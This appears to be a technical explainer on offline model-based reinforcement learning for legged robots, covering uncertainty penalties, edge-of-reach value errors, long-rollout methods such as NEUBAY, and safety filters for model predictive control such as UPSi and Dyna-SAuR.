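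In the comparison in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (also ICML 2026), VIPO had the highest averages on D4RL and NeoRL. Several other methods came close on D4RL, averaging between 80 and 82. One was the paper's own method, NEUBAY, which uses no uncertainty penalty and instead trains the policy across many plausible models. It averaged 80.1.

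### Penalties on real legged robots

D4RL's robots are simulated, but Li and colleagues applied MOPO's idea to two physical robots, the four-legged ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1. They used RWM-U, the world model that Singh later tested for calibration. Its imagined rollouts lasted up to 100 steps, compared with MOPO's usual 1 or 5. The penalty was λ times the variance of the five members' mean predictions. The policy learned only from these rollouts, without further interaction with a simulator or a robot.

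The training data mixed transitions from a simulator with transitions from the real robot, whose contribution reached 200,000 after about an hour of walking. On a normalised scale, the ANYmal D policies scored as follows in the real world:

| Simulated transitions | Real transitions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 800,000 | 200,000 | 0.91 |
| 600,000 | 400,000 | 0.78 |
| 400,000 | 600,000 | 0.59 |

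The policy that collected the data scored 0.79, and a policy trained directly in a carefully tuned simulator scored 0.88. Offline learning can therefore improve on the behaviour in its data, even on a real robot. But the best dataset was 80% simulated, and a dataset with more real than simulated data gave the worst result. Li and colleagues attribute this to the limited variety of the real recordings, which lacked risky behaviour such as failures. The simulated data included falls, which do no damage in simulation.

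The penalty's weight, λ, had the effects we would expect from the stair example. The physical robots walked well with λ = 1.0. With λ = 0.2, they moved unstably and often collided with things, despite high imagined rewards. With λ = 2.0, they stood still or made small, ineffective movements.

Zymla and colleagues could not repeat the offline training because the released code covered only online training and came without the dataset. They reimplemented the method and found in simulation that an uncertainty penalty closed the gap between imagined and simulated results. This supports using a penalty, but they did not reproduce the results on physical robots.

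### When the guarantee fails

MOPO's bound requires u to be at least as large as the model's true error everywhere, and training an ensemble doesn't ensure this. In the earlier motor example, the agent would have had to multiply the standard deviation of the five predictions by about 13 to cover the error. Singh's tests showed that in RWM-U, no fixed λ could make up the shortfall at every step.

Chen and colleagues tested whether u, MOPO's uncertainty estimate, responds to missing data. They chose 1,000 transitions from a Walker2d log and found about 50,000 with similar states and actions. They removed between 0% and 100% of these, retrained the models each time and measured u at the 1,000 chosen points. As they removed more data, u hardly changed with MOPO's training but rose steadily with VIPO's.

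The theory may guarantee little in practice, as one D4RL result shows. Half of Hopper's medium-expert log comes from a fully trained policy, so an agent whose u is admissible and small near that policy's path should do almost as well. Imitating the log scored 111.9, but MOPO scored 23.7, less than the 56.0 that MBPO scored without a penalty. MOPO scored 81.6 in a later run on an updated version of the dataset. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also notes that MOPO often fails to recover expert performance that its dataset contains. The theorem also assumes that the algorithm finds the best policy in the penalised model, so these results don't contradict it, but the practical algorithm lacks the theorem's protection.

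### Choosing λ without the real environment

Because the practical u isn't a true error bound, the theory no longer determines λ. Yu and colleagues advise a larger λ when u underestimates the error and a smaller one when u overestimates it. Held-out transitions from the log can show which is happening near the data, but not on the stairs. Choosing the λ with the highest penalised return doesn't work, because reducing λ can only raise the best penalised return, so the choice would always be zero.

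Researchers commonly choose settings such as λ and the rollout length by running the trained policies in the real environment, which for these benchmarks is a simulator. For most D4RL datasets, Yu and colleagues tried values of 1 and 5 for both settings and reported the best final result. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* states that such tuning is common practice, including for the methods it compares, and tunes two settings of its own this way. Offline learning is supposed to exclude these trials, which can also inflate the scores. If four settings were equally good and each measured score had a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring one would look about 10 points better than it was.

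The same paper shows how much λ can matter. It added a penalty to NEUBAY and divided the uncertainty by its average on each dataset, so that one λ would set roughly the same penalty strength on each. The average D4RL score was 80.1 with no penalty, 80.4 at λ = 0.2, 73.1 at λ = 1 and 57.4 at λ = 5, which suggests that a small default is fairly safe on average. But on Hopper's medium-quality data, adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, so using the same default for every dataset can miss a large gain.

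In offline model selection, designers choose λ without real trials. They train several policies with different values of λ and estimate each one's return from the log alone, which is called off-policy evaluation. One method gives more weight to logged runs whose actions the new policy is more likely to take than the old one was. If the new policy is 10% more likely to take each action in a 100-step run, that run's weight is about 13,800. If it is 10% less likely each time, the weight is about 0.00003. A few runs can therefore determine the whole estimate. Weighting also can't show the result of an action that the log doesn't contain.

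Another method trains a separate value function for each candidate policy on the logged transitions. It avoids the extreme weights, but its values for unlogged actions are still guesses, much like the world model's predictions for them. Both methods are most reliable for policies that stay close to the data, where the choice of λ matters least.

Designers can still use these estimates to discard poor candidates and then test the remaining few on the robot. This takes much less real experience than learning on the robot from the start, but a candidate like Li and colleagues' policy with λ = 0.2 could look excellent in imagined rollouts and still collide with something on its first real run.

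## Is a shorter and more pessimistic rollout always safer?

Short rollouts and uncertainty penalties both treat the model's errors as the main danger. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the learned model with the benchmark's own simulator, which has no such errors, and the agents did much worse on most datasets. If model errors were the main danger, a perfect model should have helped these offline agents, or at least done no harm.

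### Failure with a perfect model

Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true dynamics and changed nothing else. The agent still started each rollout from a logged state and ran it for only a few steps. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalties in MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE all became zero, which made the three methods the same algorithm. On nine D4RL datasets, MOBILE's average score fell from 96.7 with the learned model to 38.5 with the true dynamics.

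The paper calls this complete failure. That description fits the Walker2d datasets, where every score fell below 8, but the score hardly changed on two of the three HalfCheetah datasets. In another test, on one Walker2d dataset, the researchers mixed the learned model's predictions with the simulator's in varying proportions. MOPO failed as the mixture became more accurate.

SAC learns these tasks when it can run whole episodes in the same simulator. The offline agents had only short rollouts from a fixed set of starting states, so truncation probably caused their failure.

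### States that only ever end a rollout

Let Q(s, a) be the estimated value of taking action a in state s and following the policy π afterwards. Each imagined transition from s to s′ supplies one bootstrapped update:

Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

Each update changes the value estimate for s, using the current estimate for s′ as part of the target. The last state of a rollout appears only as s′, so that rollout never updates its value. This is usually harmless because another rollout passes through the same state earlier, and its value is updated then. But some states are so far from the logged data that no policy can reach them before the final step. Sims and colleagues call these edge-of-reach states. The agent uses their values as targets but never corrects them.

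Suppose the robot's log covers positions 0, 1 and 2 of a corridor. The robot can move one position per step, and its rollouts last three steps. It earns 0.1 for each step it stands still at position 0 and nothing anywhere else, so with γ = 0.99 the true value of position 0 is 10. A rollout can reach position 5 only on its third step, and only if it starts at position 2. Suppose also that the untrained value function assigns position 5 a value of 50.

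| Position | Earliest step in a rollout | Does training update it? | True value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | Yes | 10.0 | 47.5 |
| 1 | Start | Yes | 9.9 | 48.0 |
| 2 | Start | Yes | 9.8 | 48.5 |
| 3 | 1 | Yes | 9.7 | 49.0 |
| 4 | 2 | Yes | 9.6 | 49.5 |
| 5 | 3 | No | 9.5 | 50.0 |

Every predicted transition and reward in this example is correct, yet the robot learns to leave the only place that gives a reward and walk to position 5. In general, an error of ε at the end of a k-step rollout adds an error of γᵏ⁻ᵗε to the value of the state at step t.

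If the agent stored its values in a table, position 5 would stay at 50. A neural network shares its weights across states, so raising the estimate for position 4 tends to raise the estimate for position 5, which raises the next target for position 4. The policy adds to the problem by choosing whatever has the highest estimated value. In runs on a Walker2d dataset with a learned model and no penalty, the value estimates passed 10 billion. Values that high would require rewards of about 100 million per step, but the rewards in the rollouts averaged 3.96, the same as in the real environment, so model exploitation can't explain the explosion.

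Sims and colleagues also reproduced the failure in a small two-dimensional world where the agent's action is added to its position. Rollouts ran for 10 steps instead of the full 30, again with the true dynamics. Performance improved for about 25 epochs. The policy then began to aim for places it had never tried, and after about 160 epochs it was reaching edge-of-reach states and ignoring the reward. When they supplied the correct values for only those states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, the agent learned the task.

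An agent that can still act in the world has some protection, because it would walk to position 5, find nothing there, and add the visit to its log.

### RAVL

The repair that Sims and colleagues propose is Reach-Aware Value Learning, or RAVL. It trains N value functions, usually ten, and uses the lowest of their estimates in every target:

Qₙ(s, a) ← r + γ·minᵢ Qᵢ(s′, π(s′))

An extra term in the training loss keeps the value functions from becoming too alike. Training updates them at position 4, so they should roughly agree there, and taking the minimum lowers the target only slightly. At position 5, their values are only guesses. If one guess is 50 and another is −8, the target uses −8 or lower, and the robot stays where it is. This method uses ensemble disagreement about values instead of predicted states, so the disagreement doesn't vanish when the model is perfect.

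The scores below are averages over three datasets for each simulated body:

| Body | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker2d | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

On the full set of 12 D4RL datasets with learned models, RAVL averaged 77.3 without any penalty on the dynamics, while MOBILE averaged 80.0. On V-D4RL, where agents learn from images, RAVL averaged 37.6 and the method it extends averaged 35.5, a small gain given how much the runs varied. RAVL also worked better on V-D4RL when the researchers kept a penalty for uncertain dynamics.

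RAVL is pessimistic, so its success doesn't show that pessimism is unnecessary. The experiments suggest that a penalty on uncertain dynamics can also protect an agent from bad value estimates. Sims and colleagues argue that earlier methods worked mainly through this protection, which arose by accident because uncertain dynamics and edge-of-reach states both tend to lie far from the logged data. The overlap is only partial, since the correlation between MOPO's penalty and the spread of RAVL's value functions was between 0.27 and 0.49 on three datasets.

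The argument is also strongest on benchmarks like D4RL, where the learned models are very accurate over short rollouts. On the physical robots that Li and colleagues trained, a weak penalty led to high rewards in imagined rollouts but collisions in the real world, which looks much more like model exploitation.

### Longer rollouts with a perfect model

If truncation causes the problem, longer rollouts might reduce it. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes the trade-off for value expansion. With short rollouts, the agent makes many updates that each depend on a biased value estimate, and the biases add up over the task. In a task of 1,000 steps, information about a reward at the end passes through 200 estimates if rollouts last 5 steps, but only 10 if they last 100. However, longer rollouts accumulate more model error.

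Dropping the value estimate altogether creates a different problem. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs a task in which an agent that judges policies only by their first H rewards rates a greedy policy as optimal, even though a better policy earns more after step H. Reducing the noise in the agent's estimates wouldn't help, because the agent would still ignore the later rewards.

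Yet longer rollouts may bring little benefit even when the model is perfect. *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues, 2023) tested value expansion with the simulator as the model, using horizons from 0 to 30 steps on five control tasks. Performance usually stopped improving after about 5 steps and sometimes fell. At the same horizon, a learned model did almost as well as the simulator.

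A method called Retrace did about as well without a model. It reuses sequences of real experience and gives less weight to actions that the current policy has become less likely to take. When Palenicek and colleagues instead used the rollouts to calculate how to adjust the policy, long horizons made learning unstable even in the simulator. Some runs ended early because the adjustments grew without limit. Kubo and colleagues kept one of their two horizons short because of the same problem.

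*Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues, 2024) extends an earlier study by adding four simple video games and combining results across environments. Rollouts clearly improved final performance only when they were used to compute value targets in the simulator, and the gain peaked at around 20%.

These agents kept collecting real experience, which corrects the value function whether or not they have a model. Replacing part of a decent estimate with imagined rewards can't improve it much. An offline agent doesn't get this correction, so it probably has more to gain from relying less on its value function.

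The results of Sims and colleagues show that methods that use rollouts as extra training data, such as MBPO, don't benefit from a perfect model when the rollouts are short and the starting states are fixed. Palenicek and colleagues left such methods out of their study because they considered the benefit of a perfect model obvious.

### The worst model or the average one

NEUBAY, the penalty-free method in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, uses rollouts of several hundred steps offline. It also starts from a different objective. Many models may be consistent with the same log. If J(π, m) is the return of policy π in model m, a pessimistic agent looks for the policy with the best worst case:

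maximise over π: the minimum of J(π, m) over all plausible models m

NEUBAY follows the Bayesian approach, which weights each model by how probable it is given the log:

maximise over π: the average of J(π, m) over the plausible models m

The paper illustrates the difference with a two-armed bandit, a choice between two levers that each give a reward of 1 or 0 at random. Lever 0 gives a 1 half the time. The log contains 1,000 pulls of lever 0 and none of lever 1. Predictions from an ensemble trained on this log differ roughly ten times as much for lever 1 as for lever 0, so an agent with a large enough penalty pulls lever 0 forever. The Bayesian agent, which has a memory of the current episode, tries lever 1 when deployed and keeps pulling it only if the rewards are high.

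Suppose an episode has 100 pulls, and the Bayesian agent spends ten of them on lever 1 before settling on the better lever. The pessimistic agent averages 50 payouts regardless of lever 1's odds. The Bayesian agent averages 45.1 if lever 1 pays 1% of the time and 99 if it pays 99% of the time. In the paper's experiments, the Bayesian agent likewise lost slightly when the untried lever was worse and gained a lot when it was better. The paper also proves that datasets exist on which the Bayesian policy beats the worst-case one by a definite margin, but the proof doesn't identify any real dataset of this kind.

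The bandit agent loses at most one unit of reward on a bad pull. For the robot, the equivalent of the untried lever may be the wet stairs, where one trial could break a leg. Averaging over models would still keep the robot off the stairs if enough of them predicted a damaging fall. But if the log contains no falls, perhaps none of the models predicts one, and then neither objective accounts for the risk. A penalty on disagreement might still keep the robot away, and the paper suggests restoring penalties where safety is critical.

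### How length reduces the effect of a bad value

Without a penalty, NEUBAY needs another way to stop its value estimates from exploding. Over an H-step rollout, its updates give the first state the same kind of target as value expansion:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H₋₁ + γᴴQ(s_H, π(s_H))

where s_H is the state in which the rollout ends. (NEUBAY's value function takes the whole history of the episode as input, but the sum has the same form.) If the final estimate is wrong by ε, it adds γᴴε to the error of the target. In the corridor, position 5 was overvalued by about 40. With γ = 0.99, an error of that size at the end of a rollout has the following effect on the start:

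| Rollout length, H | γᴴ | Error passed to the first state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 39.6 |
| 5 | 0.951 | 38.0 |
| 64 | 0.526 | 21.0 |
| 256 | 0.076 | 3.1 |
| 512 | 0.006 | 0.2 |

Extending a rollout from 1 step to 5 hardly changes the result, which is why the usual short horizons give so little protection. The paper expresses this as an upper bound of γᴴε plus the discounted errors of the individual updates. But the bound is on the distance from the policy's value in the model, so it doesn't account for the model's errors. In a long rollout, the imagined rewards make up most of the target, and they have to be roughly right for hundreds of steps.

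### Keeping hundreds of steps usable

Like Infoprop, NEUBAY sets its uncertainty limit from the logged data. It calculates the standard deviation of the members' mean predictions for each logged state-action pair and uses a chosen quantile, ζ, of those values as the limit. With ζ = 0.9, 90% of the logged pairs fall below the limit. If each imagined step had an independent 10% chance of exceeding it, rollouts would last about 10 steps on average, and about 1,000 if the chance were 0.1%. In the experiments, ζ = 0.9 gave rollouts of roughly 1 to 10 steps.

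The default, ζ = 1, sets the limit at the highest uncertainty in the log. This is permissive because a single unusual transition can determine the limit. After cutting a rollout, NEUBAY still bootstraps from the last state, whereas MOReL doesn't need to because it uses an absorbing state. The paper suggests that this is how MOReL could use rollouts of up to 500 steps despite severe compounding error.

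The ensemble has 100 members, chosen from 128 trained networks by their accuracy on held-out transitions. Each rollout uses one member throughout, as in TS∞, because the objective averages over whole models. The average D4RL score was 80.1 with all 100 members, 71.6 with 20, and 65.9 with 5.

Layer normalisation inside the world model limits how far the predicted state can move during a rollout. The network predicts the change in state by multiplying k internal features by a matrix of weights, W. Normalisation fixes the length of the feature vector at √k, so one step can't move the predicted state by more than √k·‖W‖, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. After H steps, the state can have moved by at most H times that amount, so the limit grows linearly instead of exponentially. The predictions can still be wrong, but normalisation prevents the worst failures. In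 tests of models trained on six datasets with three kinds of behaviour each, the largest errors exploded in 16 of the 18 cases without normalisation and in none with it.

Uncertainty ranked the errors less reliably, with a rank correlation below 0.6 in 5 of the 18 cases. The researchers argue that this matters less for a cut-off than for a penalty, because a cut-off only has to separate severe errors from the rest.

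### What happened when the rollouts got shorter

In 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th percentile of NEUBAY's rollout lengths was between 64 and 512 steps, and the longest rollouts ran for 256 to 1,000. The researchers then shortened the rollouts, either by lowering ζ or by fixing the length. The average scores on the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets were:

| When the rollout ends | Average score |
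|---|---|
| Above the highest logged uncertainty (ζ = 1) | 80.1 |
| Above the 0.999 quantile | 69.6 |
| Above the 0.99 quantile | 45.1 |
| Above the 0.9 quantile | 22.5 |
| After 256 steps | 70.6 |
| After 10 steps | 24.8 |
| After 3 steps | 14.8 |

In the failing runs, the estimated values were far higher than the returns the policies achieved, as the edge-of-reach explanation predicts. A stricter limit on model uncertainty therefore made the agent less safe, because more of the estimate then came from a value function that was less accurate than the model. HalfCheetah was again the least affected. On its medium-expert data, NEUBAY scored about 109 at every value of ζ except 0.999, where it scored 112.

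Fixing the rollout length at 256 steps recovered most of the benefit. Going from 10 steps to 256 added about 46 points, and measuring uncertainty added about 10 more. As with the training schedule that Zymla and colleagues copied from an adaptive run, the length of the rollouts mattered more than knowing exactly where to cut them.

The bandit's advantage, learning during deployment, also seems to explain little of the locomotion result. An agent without memory averaged 75.8 on D4RL, and its 66.8 on NeoRL was slightly better than the full method's 64.7.

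NEUBAY also retains some pessimism. It keeps ten value functions and uses the lower of two randomly chosen estimates in each target, a common safeguard in online learning. Replacing this component with standard SAC lowered the D4RL average to 70.3. With SAC and ζ = 0.9, the average was 23.6, so rollout length was the larger factor.

### Where pessimism still does better

On all four benchmarks, a pessimistic method had a higher average than NEUBAY. VIPO scored 83.6 on D4RL locomotion, 3.5 points above NEUBAY, and led it by 8.6 points on NeoRL. On Adroit, where a simulated robot hand manipulates objects, the best pessimistic model-based method averaged 28.1, compared with 21.1 for NEUBAY. NEUBAY had the best average on 7 of the 33 datasets, and three of those leads were statistically significant.

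The widest gap was in AntMaze, where NEUBAY averaged 28.8 and LEQ 64.9. (Chen and colleagues list 61.0 for LEQ.) In the two largest mazes, NEUBAY scored almost nothing, while LEQ reached the goal about 59% of the time. The agent is rewarded only at the goal, so it learns little from a rollout that never gets there, however long. But these results don't support uncertainty penalties in general, since adding even the smallest penalty to NEUBAY cut its average on the other four mazes from 43.2 to 5.0. Shorter rollouts helped on the simplest maze, raising the score from 66.1 at the default to 86.0 at ζ = 0.9.

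NEUBAY's results also varied more between training runs. On Walker2d's medium data, it averaged 106.4 with a standard deviation of 23, while the best earlier method averaged 95.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Someone who can deploy only one policy might reasonably prefer the earlier method.

NEUBAY's scores, like its competitors', depend on tuning in the real environment. For each D4RL locomotion dataset, the researchers tried up to 15 combinations of the memory network's learning rate and the share of real data in training, and reported the best result.

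The paper groups the datasets by the quality of the logged behaviour and by how much of the environment it covers:

| Type of dataset | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

"Among the best" means that a statistical test found no significant difference from the top method, which is easier to achieve when results vary widely between runs. On Hopper's random data, NEUBAY scored 24.5 with a standard deviation of 28.5. The overall pattern still makes sense. An agent that stays close to poor logged behaviour is guaranteed a poor result, so it has more to gain from trying something else. If the logged behaviour is decent but covers only a narrow region, the ensemble has little data about what lies outside it, and a pessimistic agent already has something good to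 copy.

Long rollouts and pessimism can also work together. The paper describes ADM-v2, a method published at about the same time that runs full 1,000-step rollouts with an uncertainty penalty. Its long rollouts helped most when the penalty was strong and could do harm when the penalty was weak.

NEUBAY also combined a penalty with long rollouts on Hopper's medium data, which has narrow coverage. Adding the penalty raised its score from 54.2 to 105.8. Cutting the rollouts at the 0.9 quantile, with no penalty, lowered the score to 2.2.

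## How does a planner that replans at every step take account of uncertainty?

Unlike a policy trained offline, a planner that uses model predictive control can correct itself while it acts. Each new rollout starts from a real state, and the agent can decide how much risk to accept each time it plans.

### The planning loop

The robot's motor commands can take any value in a range, so it can't try every sequence of actions. Many planners search with the cross-entropy method (CEM), which draws sequences at random and gradually concentrates on the promising ones:

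1. Observe the current state.
2. Draw a few hundred action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, with a mean and a spread for each action.
3. Run each sequence through the world model and score it, for example by its total predicted reward.
4. Keep the sequences with the best scores, known as the elites, and refit the means and spreads to them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times.
6. Execute the first action of the resulting plan and return to step 1.

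Suppose a plan is a single action, the length of a stride. The robot draws strides of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 cm, and the model scores them 2, 5, 9, 8 and 1. If the planner keeps the two best as elites, the next round of draws has a mean of 35 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm, compared with 30 and 14 in the first round. Real searches are much larger. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) examines a planner that draws 300 sequences, keeps the best 30 and repeats this 30 times, so it imagines 9,000 sequences for every plan.

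Chua and colleagues combined this loop with their ensemble in 2018 and called the method PETS. It scores each action sequence by its average reward across the rollouts from trajectory sampling. An earlier neural-network planner had used a single model without uncertainty and drawn its action sequences at random, without refitting. On a simulated running cheetah, PETS needed 8 times fewer real steps than SAC and 125 times fewer than PPO, another model-free algorithm. Chua and colleagues chose to plan instead of training a policy partly because planning is simpler to implement and doesn't require fixing the task's length in advance.

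### What replanning can and can't correct

Replanning from a new observation at every step stops errors about a robot's current position from accumulating. Suppose the robot's model predicts that each stride covers 50 cm, but the real distance is 45 cm. If the robot plans 18 strides to a mark 9 metres away and walks without looking, it will stop 90 cm short. If it observes its position and replans after every stride, it will keep walking until it arrives, even though the model is still wrong.

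Replanning can't undo an action. If the robot steps onto a wet stair because the model predicts a firm foothold, it observes the slip only when it is already falling. Replanning also can't correct a bad value estimate at the end of the rollout. In the corridor example, where training had inflated the values of distant positions, a robot that replanned after every step would still walk away from its only reward, because each new plan would use the same inflated values.

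### Averages and penalties

Averaging over the ensemble, as PETS does, is the simplest way to include uncertainty in a plan. Suppose five networks predict the return of walking around the stairs and of climbing them:

| Plan | Predicted returns | Average | Standard deviation | Average minus half the deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the stairs | 10, 10, 11, 9, 10 | 10 | 0.6 | 9.7 |
| Over the stairs | 16, 15, 17, 16, −4 | 12 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

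The average gives some protection against model exploitation. If one of the five networks wrongly predicts a huge return, only a fifth of the false gain enters the score. But the average doesn't depend on how widely the predictions differ, so the robot climbs the stairs even though one network predicts a bad fall.

Subtracting λ times the standard deviation from the mean return changes the robot's choice once λ exceeds about 0.27. This is the same idea as MOPO's penalty, except that a planner can change λ for its next plan without retraining a policy. The robot will still take a risk if the predicted reward is high enough. If the four optimistic networks predicted a return of 40, the score for climbing with λ = 0.5 would be 22.4, and the robot would climb.

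### A constraint on probability

Designers who don't want the robot to make that trade can impose a constraint instead. *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression* (Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger, 2017) uses a chance constraint, which requires the robot's state to stay within set limits with at least a chosen probability at every step.

Suppose the edge of a stair is 20 cm ahead of the robot's foot. The model predicts that the foot will land at a distance with mean m and a standard deviation σ of 3 cm, and the designer wants a 95% chance that it stops short of the edge. For a bell-shaped distribution, 95% of outcomes lie below m + 1.645σ, so the constraint becomes

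m + 1.645 × 3 ≤ 20

The planner may therefore aim no further than 15.1 cm. *Zero-Order Optimization for Gaussian Process-based Model Predictive Control* (2022) gives the general rule, in which a factor α multiplies σ. For a bell-shaped distribution, α is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of outcomes falls. If the shape of the distribution is unknown, α = √(p/(1 − p)) is always large enough, but it is much more cautious:

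| Required probability, p | Furthest aim, bell-shaped errors | Furthest aim, errors of any shape |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 16.2 cm | 11.0 cm |
| 95% | 15.1 cm | 6.9 cm |
| 99% | 13.0 cm | −9.8 cm |

The negative number means that the robot would have to step backwards.

Uncertainty grows along the plan, so later steps need wider margins. If each step adds an independent error of 3 cm, the standard deviation after four steps is 6 cm, and at 95% the planner can now aim no further than 10.1 cm. This limit is too cautious if the robot will correct its course on the way. Hewing and colleagues therefore include a simple feedback rule in the predictions. If the rule removed half of any deviation at each step, the standard deviation after four steps would be about 3.5 cm, and the planner could aim as far as 14.3 cm.

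Hewing and colleagues' controller starts from a simple physical model and uses a Gaussian process to learn what that model leaves out. They tested it on remote-controlled race cars, replanning every 20 milliseconds, and the controller was faster and safer than one without the learned part. To plan that quickly, they treat the predicted distribution as bell-shaped at every step, an approximation that they acknowledge gives up strict guarantees.

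The stated probability applies to each step separately. If violations were independent, a robot with a 95% chance of staying safe at each step would have only a 36% chance of completing 20 steps without a violation. The probability also depends on how well the model's predicted spread matches its actual errors. RWM-U's predicted spread for one step was too small by a factor of about 6.6. With an error of that size, the 4.9 cm margin in the example would keep the foot short of the edge about 60% of the time instead of 95%.

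### UPSi

A stricter approach is to compute the set of all states the robot might reach and require every one of them to be safe. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, do this with an ensemble, in a method called UPSi. For a state with one number, the reachable set is an interval around the predicted value, and its half-width r grows according to

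rₙ₊₁ = |F|·rₙ + w + e

Here F is the factor by which the dynamics, including any feedback, stretch or shrink a deviation, w is the largest random disturbance, and e is a bound on the error from approximating curved dynamics by a straight line. The formula has the same form as the rule for compounding error. If w is 1 cm and e is negligible, the half-width after five steps is 6.1 cm when F is 1.1 and 1.9 cm when feedback reduces F to 0.5. When the state consists of many numbers, UPSi uses ellipsoids instead of intervals.

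These sets account for randomness in the environment but not for gaps in what the model has learned, which UPSi handles with a separate constraint. At every step of the plan, Infoprop's gain K, the share of predicted variation that comes from chance, must stay above a threshold when averaged across the state's dimensions. With a threshold of 0.9, the planner would reject any plan that includes the slide prediction from the Infoprop example, whose gain was 0.5, however large the reward after it.

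UPSi acts as a safety filter for a policy that is still learning. The policy proposes an action, and UPSi searches for the action closest to it that begins an acceptable plan. The plan must end in a region where the robot can remain safe indefinitely. This addresses irreversible actions, because the robot takes a step only if the filter has already found a safe way to continue.

Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the real reachable states lie inside the computed sets if the dynamics are smooth and Infoprop's assumptions about randomness and systematic error hold. Networks that all fail to learn a motor's force limit would violate the assumption of no systematic error, and a foot hitting the ground would violate smoothness. In a test on a cart balancing a pole, 100,000 simulated trajectories stayed inside the computed sets, but the researchers supplied the required constants and trained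 an especially accurate model.

The learning experiments used a simpler version of the filter that, according to the paper, breaks the formal guarantees. It estimates the reachable set with a bell-shaped distribution, omits feedback, and checks the model's certainty only along the central trajectory. On a simulated drone, the estimated set covered only 40% of the predicted distribution, a value chosen by trial and error. If the filter can't find a safe plan, the robot follows the rest of its last safe plan. When that plan runs out, the robot takes the policy's action without a check.

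The researchers compared this version with XMPSC, an earlier filter that also uses an ensemble but doesn't forbid uncertain regions:

| Task | Steps with no safe plan, UPSi | Steps with no safe plan, XMPSC | UPSi's planning time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 11 (0.04%) | 142 (0.56%) | 0.04–0.10 s |
| Cart and pole | 382 (0.75%) | 3,660 (7.15%) | 0.27–1.7 s |
| Drone | 430 (0.42%) | 664 (0.65%) | 10–26 s |

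The table counts only failed searches, but UPSi also reduced actual violations of the safety limits, most clearly on the cart and the drone. Its returns were similar to those of MBPO without a filter. But ten seconds per action is too slow for a drone. The filter also intervened in at least 81% of the drone's evaluation steps, although many of its corrections may have been small.

### Dyna-SAuR

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, introduces Dyna-SAuR, which avoids the slow search by learning the safety filter in advance. In each state, a network divides the possible actions into allowed and forbidden ones, and the robot executes the allowed action closest to the one its policy proposed. If the network allows only forces of 0.2 or more on the cart and the policy proposes −0.5, the cart receives 0.2.

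The filter is trained on long Infoprop rollouts. It receives a reward of 1 for each step on which the robot stays safe and the model's uncertainty stays low. If either condition fails, the reward is −100 and the rollout ends. Entering an uncertain region is therefore penalized as heavily as falling, much as in MOReL. A small extra term discourages the filter from forbidding more actions than necessary. The robot then collects real data with the filter active, which lowers the model's uncertainty in more states, so the next filter can allow more actions.

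On a task where the cart must reach a goal near the end of its track, Dyna-SAuR had at most one failure in each of ten training runs. On this task and on a simulated two-legged walker, it had at least 100 times fewer failures than the other methods tested, which included a standard safe-learning algorithm and Infoprop without a filter. It earned lower returns than Infoprop without a filter on both tasks, though.

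The failure counts exclude the initial data collection, which has no safety constraints. The cart needed 30,000 steps of this data. The walker needed 4 million, because the model must be accurate for many combinations of its six motor commands before the filter can approve any. The walker's trusted region also grew less than the cart's, and the walker's performance stopped improving.

Eisele and colleagues checked whether the cart model was accurate where its uncertainty was low. They compared its predictions with the real dynamics across two slices of the state space for the first five models of one training run. Every state-action pair in the trusted region had a one-step error below 0.01, and the model was also accurate in a large area outside it. This is good evidence for the cart, which has four state variables and one action, but it doesn't show that the same holds for the walker.

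In their position paper, Frauenknecht and colleagues write that Dyna-SAuR gives no rigorous guarantees because it learns from samples, whereas UPSi calculates reachable sets rigorously. This contrast applies to UPSi's theorem but not to the version that produced the results above, so neither method had a formal guarantee in its learning experiments.

### How far ahead a short plan can see

These safety methods limit where a plan may go, but a planner also has to identify which plans lead towards its goal. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) studies how far away that goal can be. Its planners control a simulated robot arm and receive the goal as an image. They encode the image with a pretrained vision network and prefer the actions whose imagined states are closest to the goal in the network's feature space.

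The researchers took moments from successful expert demonstrations and used an image from later in the same demonstration as the target. They then had the model rank the expert's next five control steps against 100 random alternatives. They counted the model as reliable at a given distance from the target if it ranked the expert's actions in the top 10% on average. With five-step rollouts, models built on five different vision networks were reliable only for targets five to ten control steps away. The expert took between 16 and 53 control steps to complete the tasks.

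Making the predictor 81 times larger improved its predictions but didn't extend this range. For the model built on the V-JEPA 2.1 network, training on five-step rollouts instead of single steps extended the range from five steps to ten, and training on longer rollouts didn't extend it further. But when the planning rollout was long enough to reach the target, the same model remained reliable at 20 steps, the longest distance tested.

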